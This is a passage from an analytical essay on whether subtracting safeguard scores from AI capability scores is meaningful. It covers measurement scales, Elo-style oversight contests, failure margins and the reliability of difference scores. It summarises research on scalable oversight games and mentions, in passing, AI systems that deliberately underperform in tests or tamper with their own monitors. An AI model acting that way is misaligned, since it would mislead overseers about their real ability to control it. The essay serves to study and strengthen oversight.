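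The theory treats subjective fit as critical to stress at work. Workers who don't notice that a job is beyond them may feel little strain, at least for a while. For AI safeguards, objective fit matters more, because an attacker can exploit a weak safeguard whether or not the developer believes it is strong. Good subjective fit may even add to the danger, since a developer who thinks the safeguards are adequate has less reason to keep testing them.

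The theory also describes two ways people respond to a mismatch. Coping means changing the situation, for example by getting training or negotiating a smaller workload. In defence, people change how they see the situation, by overrating their abilities or playing down the job's demands. A developer whose safeguards fall short can cope by strengthening them or restricting what the model can do, or it can lower the requirement.

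Lowering a requirement is sometimes defensive, but it can also correct an overestimate, as may have happened when Anthropic downgraded its threshold for self-replication. To judge such a change, we need to know whether it moved q(C) closer to q*(C) or further away. The margin S − q(C) doesn't show this, because lowering the requirement by two points raises the margin by two points either way.

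## Subtracting safeguards from capability

Anyone who has scored both a model's capability and its safeguards can turn the two scores into a single figure by subtraction. The result is a difference score: one measure minus another, which people then treat as a measure in its own right. The two original scores are its component measures. For capability and safeguards, the gap is:

gap = C − S

A larger gap means less protection relative to capability. A single number is convenient because a developer can plot it over time and a regulator could set a limit on it. But the gap is meaningful only if a point of capability is equivalent to a point of safeguards. Two proposals from 2026 handle that condition differently.

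### Two gaps proposed in 2026

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define a "capability–control gap" at time t:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is the ability of AI systems to do things that have serious consequences. C_control is the combined ability of developers, institutions, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt those systems. C_control covers only prevention, and the paper treats recovery after a catastrophe separately.

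If capability grows faster than control, the gap G(t) rises. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this follows from the definition and is not evidence that capability is actually growing faster. A rising gap doesn't show that control has become inadequate either, since the safeguards may have been much stronger than necessary at the start. A constant gap may also have been unsafe all along. To judge adequacy from the gap, someone would have to justify a critical value that it must not reach, and the paper does not offer one.

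Sienicki and Sienicki also say that nobody can yet calculate G(t). Neither term has an agreed measure, and without commensurate scales, on which equal numbers stand for equal amounts, the formula is only "conceptual shorthand". They reject converting both scores to run from 0 to 1, because two unrelated indices stay unrelated after the conversion. For example, the difference between a pupil's exam mark and a house's energy rating means nothing, even if both run from 0 to 1. Sienicki and Sienicki would instead describe capability by the demands it places on particular safeguards, and then test the safeguards against those demands.

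*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) addresses a narrower problem, whether people can still oversee AI companies' research as the companies increasingly use AI to do it. The paper defines the oversight gap as the oversight that the research process needs minus the oversight it actually gets. Unused capacity for oversight therefore doesn't reduce the gap. For example, a company may have the staff and tools to review every piece of code its AI agents write, but skip the review to save money.

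Automation could widen or narrow the gap between capability and safeguards. Researchers who no longer write routine code have more time to check the work of AI systems, and those systems leave detailed logs that make checking easier. But the systems also produce more code and experiments to check, and researchers who stop doing the work themselves may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

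Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for automation and its effects, but they do not calculate the gap itself. Several of the metrics relate to one side of the gap or the other. For example, incidents in which AI systems try to subvert research suggest that more oversight is needed, while time-tracking software can show how many hours researchers spend on oversight. The share of AI-generated work that turns out to have defects, broken down by how closely people reviewed it, tracks the gap directly. This metric avoids the subtraction by counting what went wrong. But someone has to find the defects, and checks designed to catch human errors may miss the kinds that AI makes.

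The paper tracks changes in the need for oversight rather than its absolute level, because people disagree about how much oversight is worthwhile. If a company lets AI make more high-stakes decisions while its researchers spend less time checking them, the gap between the oversight needed and the oversight provided has probably widened, whatever units anyone uses. But if decisions and checking hours both increase, we can't tell whether the gap has widened without knowing how many hours of checking each decision needs.

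*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) does use a single unit, percentage points of accuracy. It subtracts a monitor's accuracy from the best accuracy any monitor could achieve with the same information. That subtraction makes sense, but it compares a safeguard with an ideal safeguard and leaves out the capability of the system being monitored.

*The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents in companies, compares agents with their overseers in the units of information theory. It requires that:

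H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O)

H(A) is the variety in the agents' behaviour, and H(O) is the variety in the overseers'. On the standard definition, H(A|O) is the variety that remains in the agents' behaviour once we know what the overseers are doing. With that definition, the right-hand side of the requirement can never be larger than the left, so every overseer meets it, including one that does nothing, for which both sides are zero. The two sides need a common unit to be compared, but having one doesn't guarantee that the comparison is useful.

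### What makes two scores commensurate

Researchers who study person-environment fit have long required commensurate measures. According to Edwards and colleagues, the scores for the person and the job must refer to the same thing and use the same metric, or the idea of fit becomes meaningless. Caplan (1987), in *Person-Environment Fit Theory and Organizations*, gives the example of a car mechanic who has to keep up with technical updates. A researcher can ask how many hours of reading a week the job requires and how many the mechanic can manage. If the job requires six and the mechanic can manage four, the mechanic is two hours short.

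Caplan contrasts this with a study that measures workers' opportunities for control by asking about company policy, and their need for control with the dominance scale of a general personality test. Both measures produce numbers, but no score on the personality test corresponds to any particular company policy. Researchers who try to match the questions may still fail. Ximénez and Revuelta (2013) note that researchers often cite the need for commensurate dimensions but rarely test statistically whether they have them. Their test checks whether the questions about the person and those about the job reflect the underlying attribute in the same way.

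For an AI version of the mechanic's example, suppose a company's agents write 400 changes to its code each week. A careful check of each change takes 15 minutes, so the changes need 100 hours of review. If the reviewers have 80 hours, the gap is 20 hours, or 80 unchecked changes. The model's capability affects how long each check takes. If a better model writes subtler code that takes 20 minutes to check, the same 400 changes need about 133 hours, and the gap grows to about 53 hours.

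The scores that evaluators usually have are fractions of different things. A model might answer 90% of a set of biology questions correctly, while its filter blocks 70% of a set of dangerous requests. Subtracting 0.70 from 0.90 gives 0.20, but that result is not a fraction of anything, because the first score is a fraction of questions and the second is a fraction of requests.

### How rescaling can reverse a ranking

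Subtracting scores may not be meaningful even when they measure the right thing. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by which changes to the numbers preserve the information in them. An ordinal scale gives only an order. Stevens's example is mineral hardness, where a higher number means a harder mineral, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 8 to 9. Any renumbering that keeps the minerals in the same order gives an equally good scale.

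On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts. Celsius is an interval scale because the rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of temperature as the rise from 20 to 30. Converting it to Fahrenheit, by multiplying by one constant and adding another, keeps the steps equal, but squaring the numbers would not. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains that scales are classified this way because inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so a conclusion about length should not depend on which we use.

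AI benchmark scores are usually closer to an ordinal scale. A model that answers 90% of the questions is presumably more capable than one that answers 80%, but the gap in capability between them may not equal the gap between models that score 50% and 60%. The last few questions may be much harder than the rest.

Suppose one evaluator scores two systems, A and B, on capability and safeguards, and a second evaluator uses the square root of the capability score. Both rank A as more capable.

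| System | Capability | Safeguards | Gap | Square root of capability | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

Although both evaluators assess the same two systems, the first finds that A has the larger gap and should worry people more, while the second finds the same of B.

An ordinary choice about marking can have the same effect as taking a square root. Suppose each test task has two equally hard steps, and a system passes the task only if it gets both right. If success on one step is independent of success on the other, a system that gets each step right 95% of the time will pass about 90% of the tasks. An evaluator who marks whole tasks will report 0.90, and one who marks steps will report its square root, 0.95. B would score 0.60 by task and 0.77 by step. Nobody would think either method dishonest, but the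 choice determines which system appears less well protected.

Interval scales alone would not solve the problem, because the units also have to match. If both original scores are on interval scales but a third evaluator marks capability out of 0.8 instead of 1, A's capability becomes 0.72 and B's 0.48. The gaps are now 0.02 for A and 0.03 for B, so the order has reversed again, even though the new scale still has equal steps. Adding a constant to every capability score preserves the ranking but can turn a negative gap into a positive one, which matters if a gap of zero is taken to mean that safeguards are just enough.

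Some comparisons hold under any rescaling that preserves order. If one system is more capable than another and has weaker safeguards, its gap is larger on every such scale. But A is both more capable and better protected than B, so which of them has the larger gap can depend on the scale. This is likely to be the usual case when a developer compares its new model with its last one, since frameworks call for stronger safeguards as capability rises.

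The same problem appears in real data on education. *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3* (Bond and Lang, 2013) studied the difference in reading scores between black and white children in the United States during their first years at school. In one large survey, the gap grew as the children got older, but plausible rescalings that kept every child in the same order reversed the growth. In a second survey, rescaling greatly reduced the growth. The results depended on the scale even though both groups took the same test. A capability-safeguard gap subtracts the result of one test from that of another, so the choice of either scale can change the answer.

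Many statisticians think Stevens was too strict. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, confirm that taking square roots or logarithms leaves an ordinal scale intact, but they reject the idea that scale type should dictate which statistics people use. They argue that following such rules often makes researchers throw away information by reducing good data to ranks. Real data also may not fit Stevens's categories. Percentages, for instance, have a limit at both ends and no obvious place in his scheme. Their main argument is that researchers have broken the rules in a wide range of situations and got scientifically useful results. Stevens himself conceded that averaging ordinal scores often works.

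This is a good defence of averaging exam marks, because a school can check whether the averages predict how pupils do later. A capability-safeguard gap could be justified in the same way if it predicted harm, but there is no record of outcomes to check it against for the catastrophes that frameworks mainly address. Where evaluators do have outcomes, for instance from minor misuse, they can estimate a separate weight for each score from the data and test whether the two weights are equal and opposite, as subtraction assumes.

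### When a contest supplies the scale

The rescaling problem goes away if capability and safeguards meet in a contest and the scores come from who wins. Chess players have used such a scale for decades. In the Elo system, named after its inventor, each player has a rating, and the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two ratings. For an overseer with rating E_G and an overseen AI system with rating E_H, the formula is:

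P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

If the overseer is 200 points behind, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^0.5), or about 24%. The chance is the same whether the ratings are 1,000 and 1,200 or 2,000 and 2,200. Each extra 400 points in the gap multiplies the odds against the overseer by ten. Subtraction works here because the people who built the scale defined the ratings so that the difference between them determines the odds.

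The Rasch model, which psychologists use for tests, has almost the same formula:

P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

*S. S. Stevens Revisited* presents Rasch's method as a way to construct an interval scale from qualitative observations, whereas Stevens's classification could only label such a scale. More usefully for AI, Rasch's model puts people's ability and questions' difficulty on the same scale, based on which questions each person gets right. One unit on this scale equals about 174 Elo points. Evaluators could do the same with attacks and safeguards by running every attack against every safeguard, recording which succeeded, and fitting a rating to each attack and each safeguard.

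Subtraction works only if one number is enough to describe a safeguard. Replacing a weak filter with a better one has to improve the odds of stopping an attack by the same factor for every attack. Suppose instead that filter 1 stops attack 1 in 90% of attempts and attack 2 in only 30%, while filter 2 does the reverse. If the evaluator tests every pairing equally often, each filter stops 60% of attempts overall, so the two filters get the same rating, as do the two attacks. The model then predicts that either filter will stop either attack 60% of the time, but an attacker who knows which filter is running can choose the attack that it stops only 30% of the time.

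Ratings of this kind also depend on which opponents are in the pool. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) warns that agents that perform similarly can distort Elo ratings. In the example, if the evaluator tests nine variants of attack 1 for every version of attack 2, filter 1 wins 84% of its contests and filter 2 wins 36%, so filter 1 looks far better although neither filter has changed. This could easily happen in practice, because red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, tend to produce many variants of attacks that have already worked.

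The Elo formula can fail even when the players have a consistent order. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes games in which player 1 usually beats players 2 and 3, and player 2 usually beats player 3, but Elo rates player 2 highest. Suppose player 1 beats each of the others 55% of the time, while player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. If all pairs meet equally often, player 2 wins the most games overall and gets the highest rating, so the formula wrongly makes player 2 the favourite against player 1. A safeguard can likewise earn a high rating by stopping weak attacks very reliably while doing slightly worse than a rival safeguard against the attacks that matter.

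### What the oversight games found

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) applies contest ratings to scalable oversight, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. Developers may need this kind of oversight if AI becomes more capable than the people checking it. The researchers tested 14 language models in four games: a party game with secret roles, a debate before a judge, a review of computer code and a role-played containment exercise. In each game, one side tried to defeat oversight and the other tried to prevent that. Most models played both sides against one another. Each model received two Elo ratings per game, one as overseer and one as the overseen system.

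The researchers then compared those ratings with the models' general ability, measured by their scores on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected the ratings to stay flat while models were too weak to play, then rise in a straight line, then level off once more ability no longer helped. Ratings in a simple counting game followed this pattern. For the four oversight games, they fitted a straight line or a line with one or both flat stretches, depending on what the data supported.

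The slopes differed widely between games. In the party game, general ability helped both sides, but it helped overseers more. In the main version of the debate and in the containment exercise, more capable overseers had higher ratings, while the ratings of the overseen systems stayed roughly flat. In the code review, general ability helped the overseen system more, although overseers started with an advantage. The choice of questions could also matter, since neither side's rating changed much on one of the debate's other question sets.

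These slopes determine whether subtracting general ability scores is a sound way to predict oversight. Let the overseer have general ability x and the overseen system x + Δ, where Δ is the gap between them. If the ratings in a game follow straight lines with starting levels a_G and a_H and slopes m_G and m_H, then:

E_H − E_G = (a_H − a_G) + m_HΔ + (m_H − m_G)x

The left-hand side determines the chance of winning. It depends on the gap Δ alone only if the two slopes are equal, because otherwise the last term changes as both sides improve together. When general ability doesn't help the overseen system, m_H is close to zero, and the chance of winning depends almost entirely on the overseer's own ability rather than on the gap.

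Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of successful oversight when the overseen system is 400 points ahead in general ability. Their estimates allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and they assume the best number of steps. The estimated chances were 9.4% for the containment exercise, 10.0% for the code review, 13.5% for the party game and 51.7% for the debate. The debate result is close to chance, since a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Success generally became less likely as the gap in ability grew.

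If the 400 points had been a difference in game ratings, the formula would give the overseer about a 9% chance of winning in every game. The same difference in general ability gives different results because general ability converts into skill at a different rate in each game. Later papers tend to omit this detail. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) and *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) both describe the study as modelling oversight success as a function of the capability gap, though the second adds that some games favour overseers and others favour the system they oversee. The original paper more accurately describes oversight success as a function of both systems' capabilities.

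The estimates also extrapolate well beyond the data. The 14 models' general scores spanned 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377, so no two models were 400 points apart. The researchers extended the fitted lines and assumed that neither side would plateau. They ran the games in early 2025 with models that are now far behind the frontier, and the overseen models behaved adversarially only because a prompt told them to. The researchers acknowledge that the games are simplified. Chatbot Arena votes also partly reflect which answers people like.

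Real safeguards may not fit the contest model even with newer players. Nobody can safely observe a win rate for the security of model weights, because a successful theft would be the disaster that the security is meant to prevent. Ratings are also accurate only if both sides are trying to win. If an AI system deliberately underperformed in tests, its rating would be too low, and its overseers would look stronger than they are.

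### Load and strength

Engineers subtract for a different reason. The load on a beam and the beam's strength are both forces, so the difference between them has an obvious meaning. The margin is strength minus load, so a larger margin is safer, unlike a larger gap, and the beam breaks when the margin falls below zero.

Neither quantity is known exactly. Suppose an engineer estimates the load at 60 with a standard error of 5, and the strength at 70 with a standard error of 8. A standard error is the typical size of the error in an estimate. If the errors are independent and follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, then:

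margin = 70 − 60 = 10

standard error of the margin = √(5² + 8²) ≈ 9.4

chance of failure = Φ(−10/9.4) ≈ 0.14

Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a point a given number of standard errors from the middle. There is a 14% chance that the load is actually greater than the strength, even though the margin looks comfortable.

The risk of failure depends on the standard errors of the two scores as well as the margin between them. At a margin of 10, the risk is about 2% if both standard errors are halved and about 30% if both are doubled. Readers therefore can't judge a reported difference without knowing its uncertainty, which includes the errors in both scores.

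To use the same method for AI, we need to measure load and strength in the same unit. For misuse, that unit might be hours of expert effort. If safeguards hold for 70 hours of skilled attack, their strength is 70, and if attackers are likely to spend 60 hours, the load is 60. But once an attacker publishes a method that took 70 hours to find, the next attacker may need only minutes, whereas breaking one beam doesn't weaken others like it.

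In this version, the load also has little to do with the model's capability. It comes from people attacking the safeguards, and capability mostly determines how much harm they can do if they get through. A 14% chance of failure would be tolerable for a model that can only write offensive poems but alarming for one that can help design a weapon. Combining the chance of failure with capability requires a risk model that expresses both as probabilities of harm. The analogy is closer when the AI system itself is working against its overseers, because the load then comes directly from its capability.

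The assumption of independent errors is doubtful in both cases. Unlike the weather acting on a building, an attacker looks for the weakest safeguard, so high loads tend to arrive where strength is low. If the correlation between load and strength in the example were −0.5, the chance of failure would rise from 14% to 19%. An AI system that can tamper with its own monitors, a risk OpenAI has warned about, would produce a similar pattern, because more capability would mean both more load and less strength. Correlation can also reduce the chance of failure. If an evaluator's tests overestimate load and strength together, much of the error cancels, and with a correlation of +0.5 the chance of failure falls to about 8%.

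The meaning of the 14% also depends on what the standard errors describe. If load and strength are fixed and the engineer is unsure of them, 14% is the chance that the beam is too weak, and testing it under the same load ten times does not change that. If both vary independently each time the beam is loaded, 14% is the chance of failure each time, and the chance of at least one failure in ten is about 79%. Safeguards involve both kinds of uncertainty, because evaluators don't know exactly how strong a filter is and new attackers with different skills keep arriving.

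The bell curve is least reliable when the claimed risk is very small, as it should be for catastrophes. If a developer strengthens its safeguards from 70 to 100 and nothing else in the example changes, the margin rises to 40 and the formula gives a chance of failure of about one in 90,000. But if one attacker in a hundred is exceptionally skilled and applies a load of 100, that attacker succeeds half the time. The overall chance of failure is then about one in 200, roughly 450 times higher than the developer calculated, even though the average load has barely changed.

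## How reliable a capability-safeguard difference is

A capability-safeguard difference contains the errors of both measurements, so it can be much less reliable than either. For example, people sometimes weigh a cat by standing on the bathroom scales with it and then without it. Scales that are off by half a kilo are accurate enough for a 70-kilo person but not for a 4-kilo cat. Subtracting one reading from the other removes the person's weight, which makes up most of both, but usually doesn't cancel the errors.

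Psychologists study this problem using reliability, the share of a score's variance across the cases measured that does not come from measurement error. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If a capability test has a reliability of 0.90, then 90% of the variance in models' scores comes from lasting differences between the models, and 10% comes from errors such as lucky runs.

### The reliability formula

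Suppose an evaluator scores many models on capability, C, and safeguards, S. Each score is the sum of a true score, T, and an error, E:

C = T_C + E_C

S = T_S + E_S

A model's true score is the average it would get if the evaluator could repeat the same measurement endlessly. It may still differ from the model's real capability, because a test with a blind spot has the same blind spot every time. The reliability of each score, written ρ, is its true variance divided by its total variance:

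ρ_C = var(T_C) / var(C)

ρ_S = var(T_S) / var(S)

The gap C − S has a true part, T_C − T_S, and an error, E_C − E_S. Its reliability is therefore:

ρ_gap = var(T_C − T_S) / var(C − S)

Evaluators can't observe true scores, but they can estimate everything in an equivalent formula. Let σ_C and σ_S be the standard deviations of the two scores, which are the square roots of their variances, and let r_CS be the correlation between the scores. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which is r_CSσ_Cσ_S. If the errors have nothing to do with each other or with the true scores, all of the covariance comes from the true scores. The same amount then comes off both the true variance and the total variance:

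ρ_gap = (ρ_Cσ_C² + ρ_Sσ_S² − 2r_CSσ_Cσ_S) / (σ_C² + σ_S² − 2r_CSσ_Cσ_S)

If the two scores are equally spread out, so that σ_C = σ_S, this simplifies to:

ρ_gap = ((ρ_C + ρ_S)/2 − r_CS) / (1 − r_CS)

Suppose the capability score has a reliability of 0.90, the safeguard score has a reliability of 0.70, and both have a standard deviation of 10 points (a variance of 100). The error variance is then 10 for capability and 30 for safeguards.

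| | No correlation | Correlation of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| True variance of the gap | 160 | 40 |
| Error variance of the gap | 40 | 40 |
| Total variance of the gap | 200 | 80 |
| Reliability of the gap | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The correlation between the two scores reduces the variance of the gap by 120 units, all of it true variance. Subtracting one score from the other cancels what they have in common, just as your own weight cancels when you weigh yourself with and without a cat, but the error variance stays the same. Error therefore makes up half of the variance in the gap, a larger share than in either score alone.

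### Why capability and safeguards should be correlated

Safety frameworks require stronger safeguards for more capable models, so capability and safeguard strength will be correlated across the models of a developer that follows its framework. If every developer matched safeguards exactly to capability, the true difference between them would be the same for all models. Any variation in the measured difference would then be error, and the measure would have zero reliability. The difference therefore becomes less useful for telling models apart as developers get better at matching safeguards to capabilities.

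Research on jobs has the same difficulty. *Regression Analysis as an Alternative to Difference Scores* (Edwards, 1994) notes that people gravitate towards workplaces that resemble them, so measures of the person and measures of the job are positively correlated.

Evidence that AI capabilities and safeguards are strongly correlated is mixed so far. The UK government reports in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that safeguards are improving but protection still varies across companies. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose dangerous tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general ability.

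The choice of safety measure strongly affects how reliable the gap is. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared several safety tests with tests of general knowledge on about 20 models. Skill at recognising unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents' work correlated at +0.71 with one knowledge test. Avoidance of blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios correlated at −0.44 with a combined knowledge score. With the reliabilities in the example, the gap would have a reliability of about 0.31 using the first measure and 0.86 using the second.

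These tests mostly cover how models behave. They leave out protections such as weight security and account checks, which frameworks tie more directly to capability, so capability could correlate more strongly with a developer's full set of safeguards than with these test results.

Correlations are also hard to estimate from a handful of models. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. A developer that has tested only its own last few models therefore can't say much about how reliable its capability-safeguard difference is.

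### The dispute over difference scores

The best-known case against difference scores is Cronbach and Furby's *How We Should Measure "Change"* (1970). They focused mainly on pupils' gains between two tests, but extended the argument to any difference between two measures and concluded that such scores are "rarely useful".

Critics object to using raw differences to pick out individual models. The model with the largest measured gap probably has a capability score that came out too high, a safeguard score that came out too low, or both. In the example with a correlation of 0.60, a model whose measured gap is 20 points above average has an expected true gap only 10 points above average.

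Cronbach and Furby describe a better estimate, due to the psychometrician Frederic Lord, which gives each score its own weight. If C and S are measured from their averages, the estimate for the example is:

estimated true gap = 0.56C − 0.44S

Capability gets more weight because the evaluator measures it more reliably. If a model has average safeguards and its capability is 20 points above average, its true gap is estimated to be 11 points above average. If its capability is average and its safeguards are 20 points below average, the estimate is 9 points above average. Subtraction gives the same gap in both cases. The weighted estimate is only slightly better than the raw gap, accounting for 53% of the variance in true gaps compared with 50%. For most purposes, Cronbach and Furby preferred analysing the two variables separately to estimating a difference.

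Johns brought the criticism to organisational research in 1981. According to Edwards, Johns's main message was that the conditions that make a difference unreliable, positively correlated components with modest reliabilities, are common in practice. In *Ten Difference Score Myths*, Edwards (2001) objects to using a difference score just because it reaches a conventional reliability of 0.70. Edwards argues that researchers should ask whether the difference is more reliable than the two components used together. An evaluator who can calculate a gap already has both scores, and they contain all the information in the gap.

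Low reliability also makes real relationships look weaker. Random error multiplies a correlation by the square root of the reliability, so if true gaps had a correlation of 0.50 with later incidents, gaps measured with a reliability of 0.50 would have a correlation of only about 0.35. An evaluator might wrongly conclude that the gap hardly matters.

Williams and Zimmerman (1996) argue in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?* that textbooks made difference scores look less reliable than they are by assuming that the two scores have equal spreads and that the correlation between observed scores is fixed. Measurement error weakens that correlation, so more reliable tests raise it. In the example, error reduces the correlation between true scores from 0.76 to an observed 0.60. If better red-teaming raised the reliability of the safeguard score from 0.70 to 0.90, the observed correlation would rise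 to 0.68, but the reliability of the gap would still improve from 0.50 to 0.69.

Better measurement helps but may not be enough. If true capability and safeguard scores had a correlation of 0.90, two measures with reliabilities of 0.90 would produce a difference with a reliability of only 0.47.

Williams and Zimmerman's point about unequal standard deviations is also mathematically correct, but it is less reassuring for AI. The table changes only the standard deviations, keeping the reliabilities at 0.90 and 0.70 and the correlation at 0.60.

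| Spread of capability | Spread of safeguards | Reliability of gap | Gap's correlation with capability | Gap's correlation with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.50 | −0.12 | −0.87 |

When capability varies twice as much as safeguards, the reliability of the gap rises to 0.73. It rises because the gap now mostly reflects capability, which is measured more reliably than safeguards. The gap correlates 0.87 with capability alone, so an evaluator could get much the same ranking without testing any safeguards. Models with better safeguards also tend to have slightly larger gaps. When safeguards vary twice as much instead, the reliability stays at 0.50.

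The defence works better for pupils who take the same test before and after a course. If their marks become more spread out, the course has probably helped some of them more than others. Capability and safeguards usually share no unit, so an evaluator could double the spread of capability scores just by marking capability out of 200 instead of 100. This would raise the reliability of the gap from 0.50 to 0.73 without adding any information.

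A developer could also raise reliability by adding up many gaps. Edwards calculates that if ten squared differences each have a reliability of 0.50 and correlate at 0.10 with one another, their standardised sum has a reliability of 0.74. A total across ten kinds of threat could also be fairly reliable, but if the threats are as different as bioweapons and sabotage, it is unclear what the total measures.

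### Uncertainty about one model

Reliability describes how well a measure distinguishes between models in a group. A release decision is about one model, so the developer needs to know how far the measured gap might be from the true one.

As with the beam's margin, the standard error of the gap combines both errors:

√(10 + 30) ≈ 6.3 points

The measurement error in the gap is the same whether the correlation between capability and safeguards is 0 or 0.60, although the gap's reliability falls from 0.80 to 0.50. For a measured gap of 5 points, the 95% interval for the true gap runs from about −7 to 17. The developer can't tell whether the safeguards exceed the capability or fall well short of it, and would still have to decide what size of gap is acceptable.

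Testing a different group of models can change the reliability of the gap without changing this uncertainty. Suppose a wider mix of models doubles both standard deviations to 20 points, while the errors and the correlation stay the same. The reliability rises from 0.50 to 0.88, but the standard error for the newest model is still 6.3 points. A developer that reported only the higher reliability would overstate the strength of its evidence about that model.

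The average gap can also be measured precisely when reliability is zero. If 40 models all had the same true gap, reliability would be zero because the models would not differ. Their average measured gap would still have a standard error of only one point, which is precise enough for many questions about the industry as a whole.

For rare harms, even a large safeguard test may provide little evidence about a model's harm rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a model that produces no harmful outputs in response to 520 test prompts. If someone initially thinks harm rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely, this result lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are instead 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, it lowers that probability only to about 44%. Catastrophic misuse may be much rarer than either, so a perfect score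 on such a test barely narrows the uncertainty about S.

### How much evaluation results vary

Recent studies have estimated how much the results of AI evaluations change when they are rerun. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting the reliability of a single run as the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variance that comes from differences between the things being compared rather than between repeated runs of the same thing.

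*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) measured how much results varied between runs for AI agents that had to find and operate specialist scientific models. The researchers tried 432 configurations on each of four tasks, with five runs per configuration. In 42% of cases, the same configuration finished the task in some runs but not in others. Differences between configurations explained only 46% of the variance in scores among runs in which the agent made a genuine attempt, and 39% among all completed runs.

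Averaging helps. If a single run has reliability ρ, the average of n runs has reliability:

nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Using five runs instead of one raises reliability from 0.46 to 0.81. Wiedmann and colleagues likewise conclude that about five runs are enough, on average, to tell configurations apart.

Smaller differences take more runs to detect. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes 60,000 attempts by coding agents at software tasks. Results varied even at settings that should in theory have made the model deterministic. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs, and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36.

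Other evaluations vary much less between runs. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra averaged 90.8% over five runs on 50 computer-use tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Individual test results can still vary when the overall score is stable. In *AgentLens* (2026), the overall score of one coding agent had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale over five runs, yet half of the 32 individual tests passed in some runs and failed in others. This variation matters if a safety argument depends on whether a model can carry out a particular step of an attack.

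*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.78 for one agent's results across 87 tasks. This is higher than Wiedmann and colleagues' 0.46, but the two are not directly comparable because 0.78 describes differences between tasks and 0.46 describes differences between configurations. The formula for the gap requires reliability across models, which should account for errors from the choice of questions and graders as well as from rerunning the test. None of these studies provides that figure.

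Safeguard scores also depend on how responses are graded. Red-teamers often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that produce a harmful response, and use another AI model to judge which responses are harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight grading methods to the same responses. The choice of method and cutoff could change the success rate, and in one comparison it changed which of two models looked more robust. Rerunning the attacks with the same grader would not reveal this error.

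Different safety tests also tend to give different results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 53 models ranked on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for the same safety concept were often only weakly correlated, while capability benchmarks tended to rank models similarly even when they were meant to measure different abilities. Wang and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.22 between their agent-safety benchmarks.

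If we treated 0.22 as the reliability of a general safeguard score and kept the example's other assumptions about true scores and capability, the reliability of the gap would be about 0.34. That is probably too low, since the benchmarks disagree partly because they test different things. But an evaluator who wants a single safeguard score has to combine those things, and another evaluator may reasonably combine them differently.

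### When both errors make the gap look smaller

The reliability formula assumes that errors in the two scores are unrelated. As Williams and Zimmerman point out, errors that push both scores in the same direction make the difference more reliable. With an error correlation of +0.50 and the same true scores as before, the reliability of the difference would rise from 0.50 to 0.64.

In AI evaluations, errors may often push the capability and safeguard scores in opposite directions, because an unskilled team tends to underestimate a model's capability and overestimate its safeguards. Suppose a model's real capability is 80 and its real safeguards are 70, for a gap of 10. If the team misjudges each by 8 points, it will report 72 and 78, a gap of −6, which makes a model with too little protection appear to have more than it needs.

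Differences in skill between teams make the errors negatively correlated. At a correlation of −0.50, the reliability of the gap in the main example falls to 0.41. But if every team makes the same mistake to the same degree, every gap is too small by the same amount and the reliability doesn't change. Reliability therefore doesn't show whether the models share a bias, and repeating the same weak tests won't remove one.

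Weak elicitation can have a large effect on measured capability. Wiedmann and colleagues varied how much they told their agents, from nothing beyond the task to a full recipe. In their main experiments, this changed scores more than replacing the smallest of three language models with the largest, which has about eleven times as many parameters. Asking the agent to check its work made little difference, but giving it a tool that scored its answers raised average scores on every task. The most important factor also depended on the model. For Claude Sonnet 5, extra time mattered more than extra information. A fixed test procedure could therefore underestimate some models more than others and rank them incorrectly.

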